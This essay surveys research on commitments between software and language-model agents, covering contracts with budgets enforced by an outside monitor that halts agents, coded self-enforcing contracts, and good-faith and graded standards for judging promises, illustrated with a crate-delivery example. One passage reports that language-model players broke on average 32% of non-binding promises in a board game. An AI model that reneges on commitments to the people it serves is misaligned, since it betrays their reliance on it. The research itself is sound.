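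Soft devices have caused difficulties even with agents that learn from rewards. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) reports that such agents struggled to learn to sign contracts enforced by punishment. The researchers occasionally had to force them to sign so that the agents could learn the benefits of a contract. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that side payments and penalties change agents' incentives directly, which may not be feasible in practice.

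Language-model agents raise a more basic problem because, as Ye and Tan (2026) observe in *Agent Contracts*, people usually create such an agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves no lasting agent to sanction. The threat of a bad reputation therefore doesn't deter it. The firm that runs the agent does last, so if the carrier's dispatch agent breaks a promise, the shop can still claim damages from the carrier. The difficulty is greatest inside the firm, where one short-lived agent gives work to another.

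Ye and Tan's answer is to stop agents instead of punishing them. They describe a case from late 2025 in which two research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until their owners received a bill for $47,000. Their contract has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

I and O describe the input and the required output, S lists the tools and skills the agent may use, R sets budgets, and T sets a time limit. Φ contains weighted success criteria, and the agent has fulfilled the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a set minimum. Ψ lists the events that end the contract whether or not the agent has succeeded, such as using up any budget. Software outside the agent checks the agent's consumption after each action and halts the agent if it has crossed a limit. An agent that hands out subtasks must divide its own budget among them, so that their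 combined budgets never exceed its own.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had at most three rounds and 50,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced average token use by 90%, from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate was 52.9% with the contract and 60.0% without it, a difference of five problems. Ye and Tan report that this difference isn't statistically significant, but a test on 70 problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

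Much of the saving probably comes from a few runaway cases. Token use without a contract had a standard deviation of about 73,000, twice the average. The agents with a contract also received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the limits from that of the reminders. In a smaller test with 24 crisis messages, an agent without a contract kept evaluating its draft and never submitted it, while the one with a contract finished.

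In another experiment, teams of three agents received 50 research topics. No team ever allotted more than its total budget, but one agent used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the monitor stopped it. The software can count the tokens used by a call to the model only after the call ends, so it can't interrupt a call that exceeds the budget, only prevent the next one.

Halting a failed agent limits the loss it can cause but leaves the job unfinished. A budget would also never reveal that the driver had gone home, because an idle agent consumes nothing. Only the time limit would reveal this, and if it were 17:00, the shop would find out too late.

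### Promises that enforce themselves

If software can carry out the promised action, a hard device can perform it instead of only stopping an agent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a board game for two language-model agents. Each player has to cross a grid of red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the matching colour for every step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, apart from a few neutral ones. A player who reaches the goal gets 20 points and another 5 for each chip left over, so using chips to help the other player can lower that player's own score.

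The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps. In the basic version these promises are not binding, so a player can later refuse to pay. Each of six models from 2025 played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. On 20 boards neither player needed help, on 20 both did, and on 40 only one did. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of their promises, with rates ranging from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. These figures include failures by players who had run out of chips, so not every failure was deliberate.

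The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, another language model turned their agreement into code, and both players had to approve it. The software automatically transferred the promised chip when a player moved onto a square the contract covered. A player who had promised a chip and no longer had one scored zero. With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where only one player needed help, that player's average score rose by 68%, and the stronger player did about as well as before.

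Contracts in ordinary language worked less well than coded ones. The software stored the players' whole negotiation, and a judge model decided at each move whether the agreement covered it. On the boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 46% of games with ordinary-language contracts, 61% with no contract and 79% with coded contracts.

Under both ordinary-language and coded contracts, each player agreed to cover about 1.3 squares on average, when the other needed two, so the players still had to trade during the game. But players with ordinary-language contracts proposed about half as many further trades as those with coded contracts. When they refused a trade, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under coded contracts. They apparently treated an incomplete contract as complete.

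These results support automatic enforcement more than penalties. The score of zero is a severe penalty, but the researchers didn't test it separately from the automatic transfers, and they leave penalties for defection to future work. Each game was also a single encounter between copies of the same model, so players had no reputation to protect. A delivery would be harder to enforce automatically, because software can move chips between players but can't unload ten crates. A coded contract could release the carrier's deposit to the shop at 17:00, but somebody would still have to report truthfully whether the crates had come.

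### Calling the debtor to account

The shop may want to know what went wrong before it settles on a penalty or a payment. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that software agents should be able to ask for and give such explanations. They call the duty to explain oneself on demand "answerability". They draw on research about public institutions to divide the process into three phases. The debtor gives an account of what it did, the two sides debate it, and the creditor reaches a judgment.

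The debtor can give an account only if it has kept records. Cranefield and Oren want an agent to store what it knew at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. The carrier's log might then show that the dispatcher chose the old van because the other was being repaired. How much to record is an open question, partly because the log may contain details of other customers' orders.

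The judgment can lead to four kinds of remedy, which Cranefield and Oren take from work on public services. *Redress* supplies what was missing, for example by bringing the crates the next morning. *Sanctions* punish whoever was responsible, and *compensation* pays for the harm. A *guarantee of non-repetition* changes how the debtor works, for example by requiring a van in good repair for urgent orders. Only sanctions depend on finding the debtor at fault, so a contractor that followed every safety rule may still have to adopt a new one after an accident.

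A guarantee of non-repetition also suits agents that stop existing after the task. The shop can't punish a dispatch agent that no longer exists, but the carrier can change the instructions for the next one.

An inquiry takes time, so it isn't always worth holding one. Cranefield and Oren give the example of a taxi driver who estimates that a trip to the airport will take 20 to 30 minutes. A passenger who arrives after 25 minutes has no complaint, even if a perfect route would have taken 20. If the trip takes 31 minutes, the driver has exceeded the estimate, but most passengers wouldn't pursue the matter unless they had missed an expensive flight.

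Remedies can cause new problems. In a fictional case by Cranefield and Oren, a robot delivering supplies after an earthquake arrives hours late because its map didn't show an obstacle. It could have asked for a new map, but its rules allowed this only if the old one was at least a day out of date. The human operator shortens the limit to an hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and orders the mapping drones to fly more often by postponing their maintenance checks. A few days later, several of the mapping drones stop working.

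## Whether a good-faith effort honours a commitment

Suppose the carrier sends a roadworthy van in good time, a landslide closes the only road, and at 17:00 the shop has no crates. Under Telang and colleagues' commitment life cycle, this is a violation, just as it would be if the driver had gone home at 14:00.

In *On the Trustworthy Fulfillment of Commitments*, Durfee and Singh (2016) give the example of a physician who has at least an implicit commitment to improve a patient's condition. The treatment may fail, or the physician may stop it to deal with something more serious. Durfee and Singh hold that in either case the physician has still honoured the commitment if the treatment followed proper standards of care.

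### The case for judging by results

In the model that Singh teaches, anyone who knows the time and can see the storeroom can tell whether the carrier has satisfied or violated its commitment. In *Trustworthy Decision Making via Commitments*, Kalia, Zhang and Singh treat norms such as commitments as a standard of correctness for agents' interactions and a basis for holding agents accountable. If the standard were how well the carrier planned, the shop would depend on the carrier for most of the evidence.

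The shop also needs crates, not effort, and its storeroom is just as empty after a landslide as after a swindle.

The carrier is also usually better placed to bear the risk. It knows how often roads close and vans break down, and it can spread the losses over hundreds of trips. If one careful delivery in 50 fails and each failure costs 100 in damages, the carrier can add 2 to its price. Because it pays for failures, it has a reason to keep a spare van whenever that costs less than the failures it prevents, and nobody has to check its precautions. A carrier that doesn't want to bear the risk of landslides can add "if the road is open" to the antecedent.

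Judging by results needn't mean blaming the carrier. A violation means only that the promised result didn't come, and the freight exchange may still excuse it. But the verdict "violated" alone doesn't help a shop decide whether to hire the same carrier tomorrow, or help a well-meaning carrier choose a van at 15:00, when it can't yet know which will arrive.

### Committing to a policy

Durfee and Singh argued in 2015 that agents in an uncertain world should make a different kind of promise. Their argument has four steps:

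1. An agent controls its actions but not their outcomes.
2. An agent can commit only to what it controls.
3. An agent can therefore commit only to a way of acting, that is, to a policy.
4. Other agents care about the outcome, so the policy must make the outcome likely enough.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might meet. A plan can fail when something unexpected happens, but the carrier's policy already includes what to do if the van breaks down or the ring road is shut. The debtor honours its commitment, on this view, by following a policy that gave at least the promised chance of success when it made the promise. Writing π for the policy, T for the deadline and p for the promised chance, the condition is

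Pr(the consequent holds at T | the situation when the debtor made the promise, π) ≥ p

Durfee and Singh describe such a policy as meeting the commitment "in expectation", meaning that its probability of success is at least what the debtor promised, whether that was 0.9 or 0.1. The debtor needn't do its best, and if it promised only 0.1, it needn't even make success more likely than failure.

The chance of success must be measured at the time of the promise, because bad luck can make a standard applied later impossible to meet. Once the landslide has closed the only road, no policy gives the carrier a 90% chance, so under a rule that required 90% at every moment, any debtor this unlucky would be in breach.

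The table compares the two views for a carrier that promised a chance of 0.9. The old van breaks down on every fourth trip.

| What the carrier did | What happened | Verdict by result | Verdict by good faith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sent a sound van in good time | Crates arrived | Satisfied | Honoured |
| Sent a sound van in good time | Landslide | Violated | Honoured |
| Relied on the old van | Crates arrived | Satisfied | Not honoured |
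| Relied on the old van | Breakdown | Violated | Not honoured |

The third row is the odd one. The shop has its ten crates on time, and yet the carrier has broken its commitment.

The weak point in the argument is the second step, because people can owe a result even though nobody can guarantee one. A manufacturer that gives a one-year warranty doesn't control every bearing in the machine, but it agrees to take responsibility for failures. The argument shows only that promising a result is risky, not that it is impossible.

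The view is more convincing as advice to a debtor that already wants to keep its word. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Semantics and algorithms for trustworthy commitment achievement under model uncertainty*, assume cooperative agents, which need to know what keeping a commitment requires of them but don't need incentives to do it. They contrast this with trade in goods and services, where incentives are the main concern. The carrier and the shop are closer to trade, where judging by results works well.

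Earlier researchers attached probabilities to commitments only as predictions of what the debtor's current plan would lead to, so a carrier that changed its plans could send the shop a lower probability. Durfee and Singh make the probability binding. Zhang and colleagues also present it as shorthand for a long list of conditions. A factory could promise goods provided that its suppliers are punctual, its workers don't strike and its shippers deliver, but the buyer couldn't check these conditions or tell how likely they were. The factory could instead give a single probability that covers them all.

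Judging conduct has a forerunner in logic. *A Question of Trust* (Müller, 2006) assigns degrees of stringency to both commitments and the strategies an agent might follow. For Müller, an agent lives up to a commitment if its strategy is at least as stringent as the commitment requires.

### The permitted policies

A debtor that promises a minimum chance of success can choose any policy that meets it. Suppose the sound van arrives on time in 96% of trips and the old van in 75%. If the carrier keeps a spare van ready that can rescue four out of five breakdowns, the old van's chance rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. A carrier that has promised 0.9 can then use the sound van, or the old van with the spare, but not the old van alone. It can also choose between the vans at random, sending the sound van on five trips in seven and the old van without the spare on two, since that averages exactly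 0.9.

If the carrier raises the promised chance or brings the deadline forward, the set of permitted policies may shrink but can't grow, and the promise is at least as useful to the shop as before. If no policies are permitted, the carrier can't make the promise in good faith.

The difficulty comes when the debtor learns something after promising. Durfee and Singh focus on what it learns about its own rewards, for example when a café phones at 14:10 and offers the carrier a better-paid job. They let the debtor change course only if it could have chosen the resulting policy at the outset, and they compare three algorithms for doing this.

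| Algorithm | How the debtor decides | The café's call at 14:10 | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expanded belief state | Before promising, plans a response to everything it might learn about its rewards | The policy already includes an answer | One calculation, but on a problem that grows exponentially |
| Mean reward | Picks the permitted policy that is best for its average expected rewards and never changes it | Ignored | One ordinary calculation |
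| Iterative mean reward | Picks a policy in the same way, then looks for a better permitted one whenever it learns something | Accepted if a permitted policy that fits the carrier's actions so far makes room for it | At most one ordinary calculation per step |

A "belief state" combines the agent's physical situation with its current beliefs about its rewards. Planning over all belief states gives the highest expected reward. The mean-reward algorithm is safe because new information about rewards changes only how much the carrier likes being at the shop, not its chance of getting there. The carrier can always ignore the café and carry on. Durfee and Singh report a proof that the iterative version earns, on average, at least as much as the mean-reward algorithm and no more than full planning. They later published a sketch of the proof with Qi Zhang and others.

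Most software agents don't calculate policies like this. Durfee and Singh suggested in 2016 that an agent with ordinary plans could commit to carrying out one of a set of plans. The promise would be only as strong as the least reliable plan in the set, so the agent would need a way to rank its plans by reliability.

### The gate

In their main example, a robot can open a gate that would give a human user a shorter path to her destination. The robot's area has two switches, and each attempt to use one has a 0.7 chance of working. One switch is where a crowd may gather, which would make going there undesirable for the robot.

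With time for one try, the robot can promise at most a 0.7 chance of opening the gate. With time for two, the chance is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, so it can promise 0.9. The robot has honoured its commitment even in the 9% of cases where the gate stays shut. But if it promised 0.9 and meant to leave after one try whatever happened, it broke the commitment, even if the gate opened on the first try.

Durfee and Singh also calculated which promise gives the robot and the user the highest joint reward. With time for two tries, the best promise was about 0.9 under full planning and under the mean-reward algorithm, but 0.75 under the iterative algorithm. The weaker promise leaves more policies available to a robot that expects to change its mind. A robot at the switch could keep the 0.75 promise by trying again after only about a quarter of its first failures.

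A second version keeps only one switch, which always works. Going to it is equally likely to bring the robot a reward or a large penalty, and the robot learns which after its first step. An open gate is worth 3 to the user.

| Promised chance | Robot's reward if the switch is rewarding | If it is costly | Robot's average | User's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promise, robot goes to a safe place | | | −0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
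| 1 | 1.01 | −5.01 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | −0.81 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Durfee and Singh print −3 where the table has −2. They use −1 as the average reward at the switch, but that reward is either 1 or −2, which averages −0.5. This error doesn't change the ranking. The user's gain of 1.5 assumes that half the chance is worth half as much to her. If she has to take precautions in case the gate stays shut, half the chance is worth less than that, and the promise of 0.5 ranks higher only if her gain is above 0.9.

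A robot that promised to open the gate with certainty has to go to the switch and lose 5.01 when the costs turn out high. A robot that promised a probability of 0.5 goes to the switch if doing so is rewarding and to the safe place if it isn't. The 0.5 is the chance that the robot will decide opening the gate isn't worth it, and has nothing to do with a faulty switch.

This is close to a commitment that Durfee and Singh reject, one that holds only if no better goal comes up. Their version is better for the user because she knows the chance and can plan for it. But a selfish robot that planned ahead would behave the same way without promising anything, since going to the switch only when it is rewarding earns it 0.1 on average instead of −0.8. The promise therefore gives the user reliable information but no extra effort from the robot.

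The iterative algorithm can't find this policy because it plans with average rewards, which limits its options to going to the switch or staying away. In 2015 Durfee and Singh were developing an extension that could. A robot that has promised a 0.5 probability of opening the gate may first plan to toss a coin to choose between the switch and the safe place. If it learns after its first step whether going to the switch is rewarding, it can replace the coin toss with the rule "go if it is rewarding". At the start, both policies had a 50% chance of opening the gate, so the robot may replace one with the other.

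A robot that turns away from the switch looks to an observer as though it has abandoned its commitment. Zhang and colleagues criticise the abandonment detector of Pereira and colleagues for this reason, saying it assumes a debtor must pursue its commitment single-mindedly. The criticism is a little unfair, since the tolerance threshold θ allows for some unhelpful steps. But no value of θ can distinguish a debtor that has given up from one whose promise allowed it to stop in exactly this situation.

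### What the creditor can check

The shop can see whether the crates arrive but not which policy the carrier followed. If the carrier promises a 0.9 chance of delivery and keeps that promise on ten independent deliveries, three or more will still fail about 7% of the time. If it uses only the old van, which has a 0.75 chance, three or more will fail about 47% of the time. A shop that complains at the third failure would therefore accuse about one honest carrier in fourteen and miss more than half of the careless ones.

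A longer record helps a shop distinguish honest carriers from those that use only the old van. Over 100 deliveries, a shop that sets the threshold at 17 failures would wrongly accuse about 2% of honest carriers and miss about 2% of those that use only the old van. A shop that has ordered from a carrier only once can learn very little from a failure.

Watching the carrier's actions doesn't settle the matter either, because a policy includes what the debtor would have done in situations that never arose. If the gate opens at the first try, nobody can tell whether the robot would have tried again. And if the carrier is allowed to draw lots, seeing the old van on the road proves nothing, because this may be one of its two trips in seven.

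Durfee and Singh acknowledge the problem. They note that in American disputes over medical care, an impartial expert often reviews the doctor's decisions one by one. For software agents, they suggest that a certifying body could examine and approve how an agent makes decisions. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues still list verification as an open question. An expert could review the decision logs that Cranefield and Oren propose, but the carrier would write those logs itself.

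It also matters whose probabilities count. Durfee and Singh assume that the debtor has an accurate model of how its actions work, and explicitly set aside inaccurate models. A real carrier may sincerely believe that its old van is reliable, and so estimate a 95% chance of success for a policy that anyone else would rate lower. Standards of care avoid this problem for physicians because the profession sets them, and a physician's private optimism is no defence. A freight exchange could do the same by publishing breakdown rates for each type of van.

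### How much to promise

A debtor can make any commitment easy to honour by promising only a low chance of success. A carrier that promises a 0.1 chance of delivering may send the old van by the longest road and still act in good faith. The definition allows this, so the creditor has to demand more. A shop that would replace any carrier with less than a 0.6 chance of delivering can turn down a promise of 0.5, and if the promised figure is trustworthy, the shop no longer has to guess the carrier's chances. Durfee and Singh give the example of a software agent that can promise an analysis within two minutes with a chance of 0.95 or within one minute with a chance of 0.5. The user prepares to use the result if she gets the first promise, but starts doing the analysis herself as a back-up if she gets the second.

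Calculating the most a debtor can promise is straightforward if its model is right. *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments* (2020) treats the debtor as if it cared only about the promised condition holding at the deadline, and finds its best policy for that goal. The chance of success under this policy is the highest probability the debtor can promise. But the shop needs the carrier's model to make this calculation, and the carrier may prefer not to share it.

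The highest possible promise isn't always the best one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with two agents in an L-shaped maze. One agent, the provider, can walk down a corridor and close a door. Until it does, a strong wind stops nine in ten of the other agent's moves towards its goal. The provider likes being near the door in one case out of three, but it doesn't know at first whether it will.

| The provider's promise to close the door | Provider's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
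| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None; it predicts a chance of 1/3 and pleases itself | 9.17 | 4.33 | 13.50 |
| 0.6 | 9.06 | 6.84 | 15.90 |
| 0.7 | 8.62 | 7.79 | 16.41 |
| 0.8 | 7.38 | 8.73 | 16.11 |
| 1 | 4.90 | 10.61 | 15.51 |

Zhang and colleagues print 15.61 as the total for 0.8, but the two rewards add up to 16.11. A promise of 0.7 still gives the highest total. At 0.7, the provider's reward is 0.55 lower than if it considered only its own reward, and the other agent's is 3.46 higher. Raising the promise from 0.7 to 1, which is certainty, lowers the provider's reward by another 3.72 and raises the other agent's by only 2.82. This is a good argument for partial promises within a team that shares its rewards, but a shop that gets no share of the carrier's savings would prefer a promise of 1.

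### When the debtor learns how the world works

New information about rewards never makes a policy less likely to succeed, but new information about roads, vans and bridges can. Durfee and Singh left this second case open in 2015. A debtor may discover that its original policy is hopeless, and a faithful debtor should arguably then switch to a policy outside the permitted set. But if debtors may leave the set whenever their beliefs change, the commitment no longer restrains them. They also can't be required to restore the promised chance of success from their current state, because there may be no policy that does so.

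Two later papers give different answers. Suppose the ring road crosses a bridge that has a 0.8 probability of being open. A van on the ring road is certain to deliver the crates in time if the bridge is open, but will be late if it is closed. A van on the town road has a 0.7 probability of delivering them in time, whether or not the bridge is open. These figures are illustrative and come from neither paper.

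| Policy | Bridge open | Bridge closed | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take the ring road regardless | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Take the town road regardless | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| Check the traffic report, then choose | 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.7 |

In *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) require the promised chance to hold in every world the debtor considers possible. The carrier could therefore promise at most 0.7. This protects the shop from a carrier that overestimates the odds that the bridge is open, because those odds don't enter the calculation. But it also lowers the chance a debtor can promise, and reduces it to zero if nothing works in even one possible world.

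In their 2020 article, Zhang and colleagues use the average instead, weighting each world by how likely it seemed when the debtor made the promise:

Σₖ μ₀(k) × Pr(success | world k, π) ≥ p

where μ₀(k) is the initial probability of world k. The carrier can now promise up to 0.94, but it may also honour a smaller promise by failing completely in some worlds. One of their test problems has a small maze that may be empty, contain food or contain fire, with equal chances. An agent that has promised to reach the exit with a chance of 0.5 does best by leaving in the empty and fire mazes and staying with the food in the third. It reaches the exit in two worlds out of three, which is more than it promised.

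The article also allows the debtor to change policy along the way, but only if the new policy has at least as high a chance of success as the old one would have from the present situation, given everything the debtor has learned so far. If every revision meets this condition, the overall chance can't fall below the one the debtor started with.

The rule closes a loophole in the iterative algorithm, which checked only that a new policy matched the debtor's past actions and had the promised chance of success from the start. Zhang and colleagues report that a dishonest debtor could exploit this in rare cases. Suppose that after a morning job, the van is equally likely to end up at a north or south depot, and it can reach the shop from either. The carrier promises a 0.5 chance of delivery and plans to deliver only from the north. If the van ends up in the south, the carrier keeps this plan and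 does nothing. If it ends up in the north, the carrier switches to a plan to deliver only from the south, which also had a 0.5 chance from the start. Either way, the shop gets no crates. Under the new rule, a carrier whose van is in the north must deliver, because its original plan was to deliver from there.

But few creditors would accept a rule this lenient. Suppose the carrier promised 0.8 and chose the ring road regardless, and at 15:30 it hears that the bridge is closed. Its old policy now has no chance, so any new policy is good enough, including going home, even though the town road would still give the shop a 70% chance. The carrier's promise allowed for failure whenever the bridge was closed, so by the definition it has done nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of a surgeon, but a surgeon who finds that the planned procedure can't work is expected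 to try a sound alternative if there is one. A shop could protect itself by asking for 0.9, which the carrier can meet only by checking the report first, or by adding a duty to keep trying while any reasonable way remains.

Even a debtor that keeps its word leaves the creditor with some uncertainty. A shop promised a 90% chance of ten crates by 17:00 still doesn't know whether they are likely to come at 13:00 or at 16:55. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, prove that a creditor can limit its possible loss by assuming that the result won't come before the deadline. They also prove that no such limit exists for promises to keep something as it is, such as keeping an open door open. They suggest that these promises should include more detail about what the debtor will do, although this would give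 the debtor less freedom.

### Obligations of means and of result

Lawyers have long used both standards. French law and other legal systems influenced by it distinguish an obligation of means from an obligation of result. A doctor normally owes a patient careful treatment, not a cure, whereas a carrier of goods normally owes delivery.

The practical difference is who has to prove what. If a carrier owes a result, the shop only has to show that the crates didn't come, and the carrier is liable unless it can prove an outside cause that it could neither foresee nor prevent. A sudden landslide may qualify, but a worn-out engine won't. If a doctor owes means, the patient has to show that the doctor took less care than a competent doctor would have. This is much harder because the patient can't directly see how much care the doctor took, just as the shop can't see the carrier's policy.

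Good-faith semantics resembles an obligation of means, with a required probability of success in place of the standard of care. It excuses more than the law does when a carrier owes a result, because an ordinary breakdown excuses a carrier that promised a 0.9 probability of delivery just as a landslide would. It can also be stricter than the law, because a debtor whose effort fell below the required probability violates the commitment even if the goods arrive on time, when the law wouldn't normally hold the debtor liable for non-delivery.

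The two kinds of promise even fit into the same notation. The carrier can make either of these commitments:

C(carrier, shop, shop has paid by noon, carrier has delivered ten crates by 17:00)

C(carrier, shop, shop has paid by noon, carrier has followed a policy with a 90% chance of delivering ten crates by 17:00)

After the landslide, the careful carrier has violated the first commitment and satisfied the second. Whether good faith is enough depends on which promise the carrier made. If it said only "ten crates by 17:00", the shop could reasonably take that as a promise to deliver the crates. A debtor that wants to answer only for its effort should say so before the creditor relies on the promise, and be ready to show how it made its decisions.

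### Effort and the sense of commitment

People's feelings about commitments are less clear-cut than either standard. Chennells and Michael (2022), in *Breaking the right way*, study the "sense of commitment", the motivation to do something because another person expects it and may be relying on it. Unlike a formal commitment, it comes in degrees and can exist without any promise. *The Compass of Commitment* treats it as a disposition that helps people persist in joint activities and resist distractions.

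A partner's effort is one of the things that strengthen a person's sense of commitment. In *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity are boosted by perception of a partner's effort*, an experiment Chennells and Michael published in 2018, participants and their partners both had to work for shared rewards. Participants persisted longer and earned more points when they believed that their partner had put in a lot of effort than when they believed that the partner had put in little. Chennells and Michael also describe an earlier experiment in which a partner's effort made people persist longer at a boring task.

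These results suggest that a carrier delivering the crates will be more reluctant to give up if it knows that the shop has paid someone to clear the storeroom. But both experiments were about how a partner's past effort affects what people do next, not whether people regard a commitment as kept when somebody has tried hard and failed, so they don't settle whether to judge by results or by conduct.

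Chennells and Michael's theory of how people back out of commitments is more relevant to the landslide. In their example, James has agreed to go for a walk with his friend Giulia. That morning he would rather stay at home, either because he has met someone new or because a pipe is leaking in his bathroom. They propose that he imagines negotiating with Giulia and how she would react, and that the resulting feeling guides his decision. The more she expects him and the more she has given up to be there, the harder it is for him to stay at home. This would explain why a good reason doesn't always end guilt. They note that people can feel they have broken a commitment even after the other person has released them.

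It also matters whether James can warn Giulia, because without a message she will keep waiting in the park. The driver blocked by the landslide can't deliver the crates, but he can at least phone the shop.

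## Measuring how far a promise was kept

Suppose one carrier's driver unloads seven of the ten crates at 16:40 and brings the other three at 18:00, while another carrier's driver unloads nothing. Both carriers have violated their commitments if judged by results, yet the shop would much rather deal with the first. Judging by good faith may not separate them either, since both may have followed equally careful policies. The remaining option is to judge by degree, using a number from 0 to 1 to measure how close the debtor came to what it promised.

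In *Promises Kept, Promises Broken*, Simari, Broecheler and colleagues (2008) built a formal framework for measuring how far a promise was kept. They wanted to use a debtor's record to estimate how well it will keep its next promise. The creditor decides which substitutes it would accept and how far any other delivery falls short, and a formula turns these distances into a score.

### How far a delivery is from the promise

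A store that ordered blue balls may be equally satisfied with green ones. The framework lets each creditor specify which actions it accepts in place of others. It compares sets of actions, so two packages of four green balls each can together meet one promise of five balls and another of three.

For everything else, the creditor chooses a distance. The store might count 1 for each missing ball and some very large number for balls of the wrong colour. The distance from a promise of ten to a delivery of seven can be greater than the distance from a promise of seven to a delivery of ten, because three missing balls are usually worse than three extra ones. Simari and colleagues allow any distance that satisfies six axioms.

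| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | The distance between two actions is 0 exactly when the creditor accepts the second in place of the first | If green crates will do, they are at distance 0 from blue ones |
| A2 | Adding a further difference that matters to the creditor increases the distance | Seven crates of the wrong glass are further from the promise than seven of the right glass |
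| A3 | If the creditor accepts one action in place of another, both are equally far from any promise | Seven green crates are as far from ten blue ones as seven blue crates are |
| F1 | Timing can't reduce the distance | Arriving early doesn't make up for missing crates |
| F2 | Doing nothing is at infinite distance from the promise | No van comes |
| F3 | For an action at the promised time, only the difference between the actions counts | Seven crates at the promised time are three crates short and nothing else |

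None of these axioms requires seven crates to count as closer to ten than three crates do, because A2 only covers differences added to existing ones. The creditor has to build that ranking into its distance.

A3, however, is too strong. Suppose the shop accepts toughened glass in place of plain glass. By A3, the two are equally far from any promise, including a promise of toughened glass. Toughened glass is at distance 0 from that promise, so plain glass must be too, and the shop has to accept plain glass when it ordered toughened. A3 also rules out one of the article's own examples, in which a buyer tolerates an error of 0.3 mm. The buyer accepts 5.2 mm screws for 5 mm ones and 5.4 mm for 5.2 mm, but not 5.4 mm for 5 mm. The formula for the score works without A3, so a creditor can leave it out.

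The axioms put few limits on how to measure early and late deliveries, because the harm they do varies. An early email does almost no harm, but a shop that gets its fish early needs room in the refrigerator. The simplest version of the measure adds a fixed penalty for each unit of time before or after the agreed moment. The carrier promised its crates *by* 17:00, so the shop would set no penalty for early arrival.

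### From distance to score

A promise may have several parts. Write ωᵢ for the share of the promise that part i makes up and φᵢ for the distance between that part and the action that counts towards it. Then

degree of fulfilment = e^(−Σ ωᵢφᵢ)

A distance of 0 gives a score of 1, a distance of 1 gives 0.37, a distance of 3 gives 0.05, and an infinite distance gives 0. If the shop counts each hour of delay as a distance of 1, the driver who brought seven crates on time and three at 18:00 scores e^(−0.3×1) = 0.74. If one of those three had come at 19:00 instead, the score would be 0.67. Simari and colleagues expect most readers to rank such deliveries the same way the scores do.

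To judge a debtor's whole record, they take an average in which old promises count for less:

overall degree = Σ γ^(aⱼ) × dⱼ / Σ γ^(aⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the score of promise j, aⱼ is the time since it fell due, and γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. If γ = 1, every promise counts equally. If γ = 0.9 and time is measured in months, a promise that fell due three months ago has a weight of 0.9³ = 0.729. Each further month multiplies all the weights by 0.9, so the average doesn't change until a new promise falls due. The creditor can then update the average with the new score without going through the whole record again.

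In the article's example, a supplier has made three promises to a store, and the store looks back on them one unit of time after the last.

| Promise | Delivery that counts towards it | Score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 blue balls at time 1 | 5 blue and 3 dark blue balls at time 1 | 0.246 | 0.729 |
| 5 green shirts at time 2 | 5 of the 20 green shirts that came at time 3 | 1 | 0.81 |
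| 15 green shirts at time 3 | The other 15 shirts | 1 | 0.9 |

Simari and colleagues divide the promise of ten balls into parts of seven and three. The five blue balls count towards the part of seven, at a distance of 2, and the dark blue balls count towards the part of three, at a distance of 0. The score for this promise is e^(−(0.7×2 + 0.3×0)) = 0.246. The weighted average score for all three promises is 1.889/2.439, or 0.774.

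These numbers depend on counting dark blue as blue and five shirts that came one unit late as on time. Both assumptions are generous and don't match the distances defined in the example. With the stated penalty for lateness, the promise of five shirts scores 0.37 and the overall degree falls to 0.56. If dark blue doesn't count as blue, the promise of balls scores 0 and the overall degree is 0.49.

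### Which delivery counts towards which promise

The store also had to decide that five of the twenty shirts belonged to one promise and fifteen to another. Simari and colleagues call such an assignment an "enactment mapping". It may divide promises and deliveries into parts, but no part of a delivery can count twice. Any part of a promise without a matching delivery counts as undone.

The choice of mapping can matter more than the delivery. The article doesn't include the following calculation, which applies the formula to the ten crates. Seven crates arrive on time, three never come, and each missing crate adds 1 to the distance.

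| How the shop matches seven crates to the promise of ten | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole promise against the whole delivery | e^(−3) | 0.05 |
| Seven crates as delivered, three as undone | e^(−(0.7×0 + 0.3×∞)) | 0 |
| Six crates against six, four against one | e^(−(0.6×0 + 0.4×3)) | 0.30 |

The most natural description, seven crates delivered and three missing, gets the lowest score because F2 assigns a missing action an infinite distance. A less natural division into six and four raises the score to 0.30, although the shop has the same crates. A carrier and a shop that use the formula should therefore agree in advance how to divide a promise.

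They also need to agree on the unit of distance. If each missing crate adds 1 to the distance, a delivery of 97 crates out of 100 scores 0.05, the same as seven out of ten. If the shop measured the missing share of the order instead, seven crates out of ten, matched as a whole, would score e^(−0.3) = 0.74.

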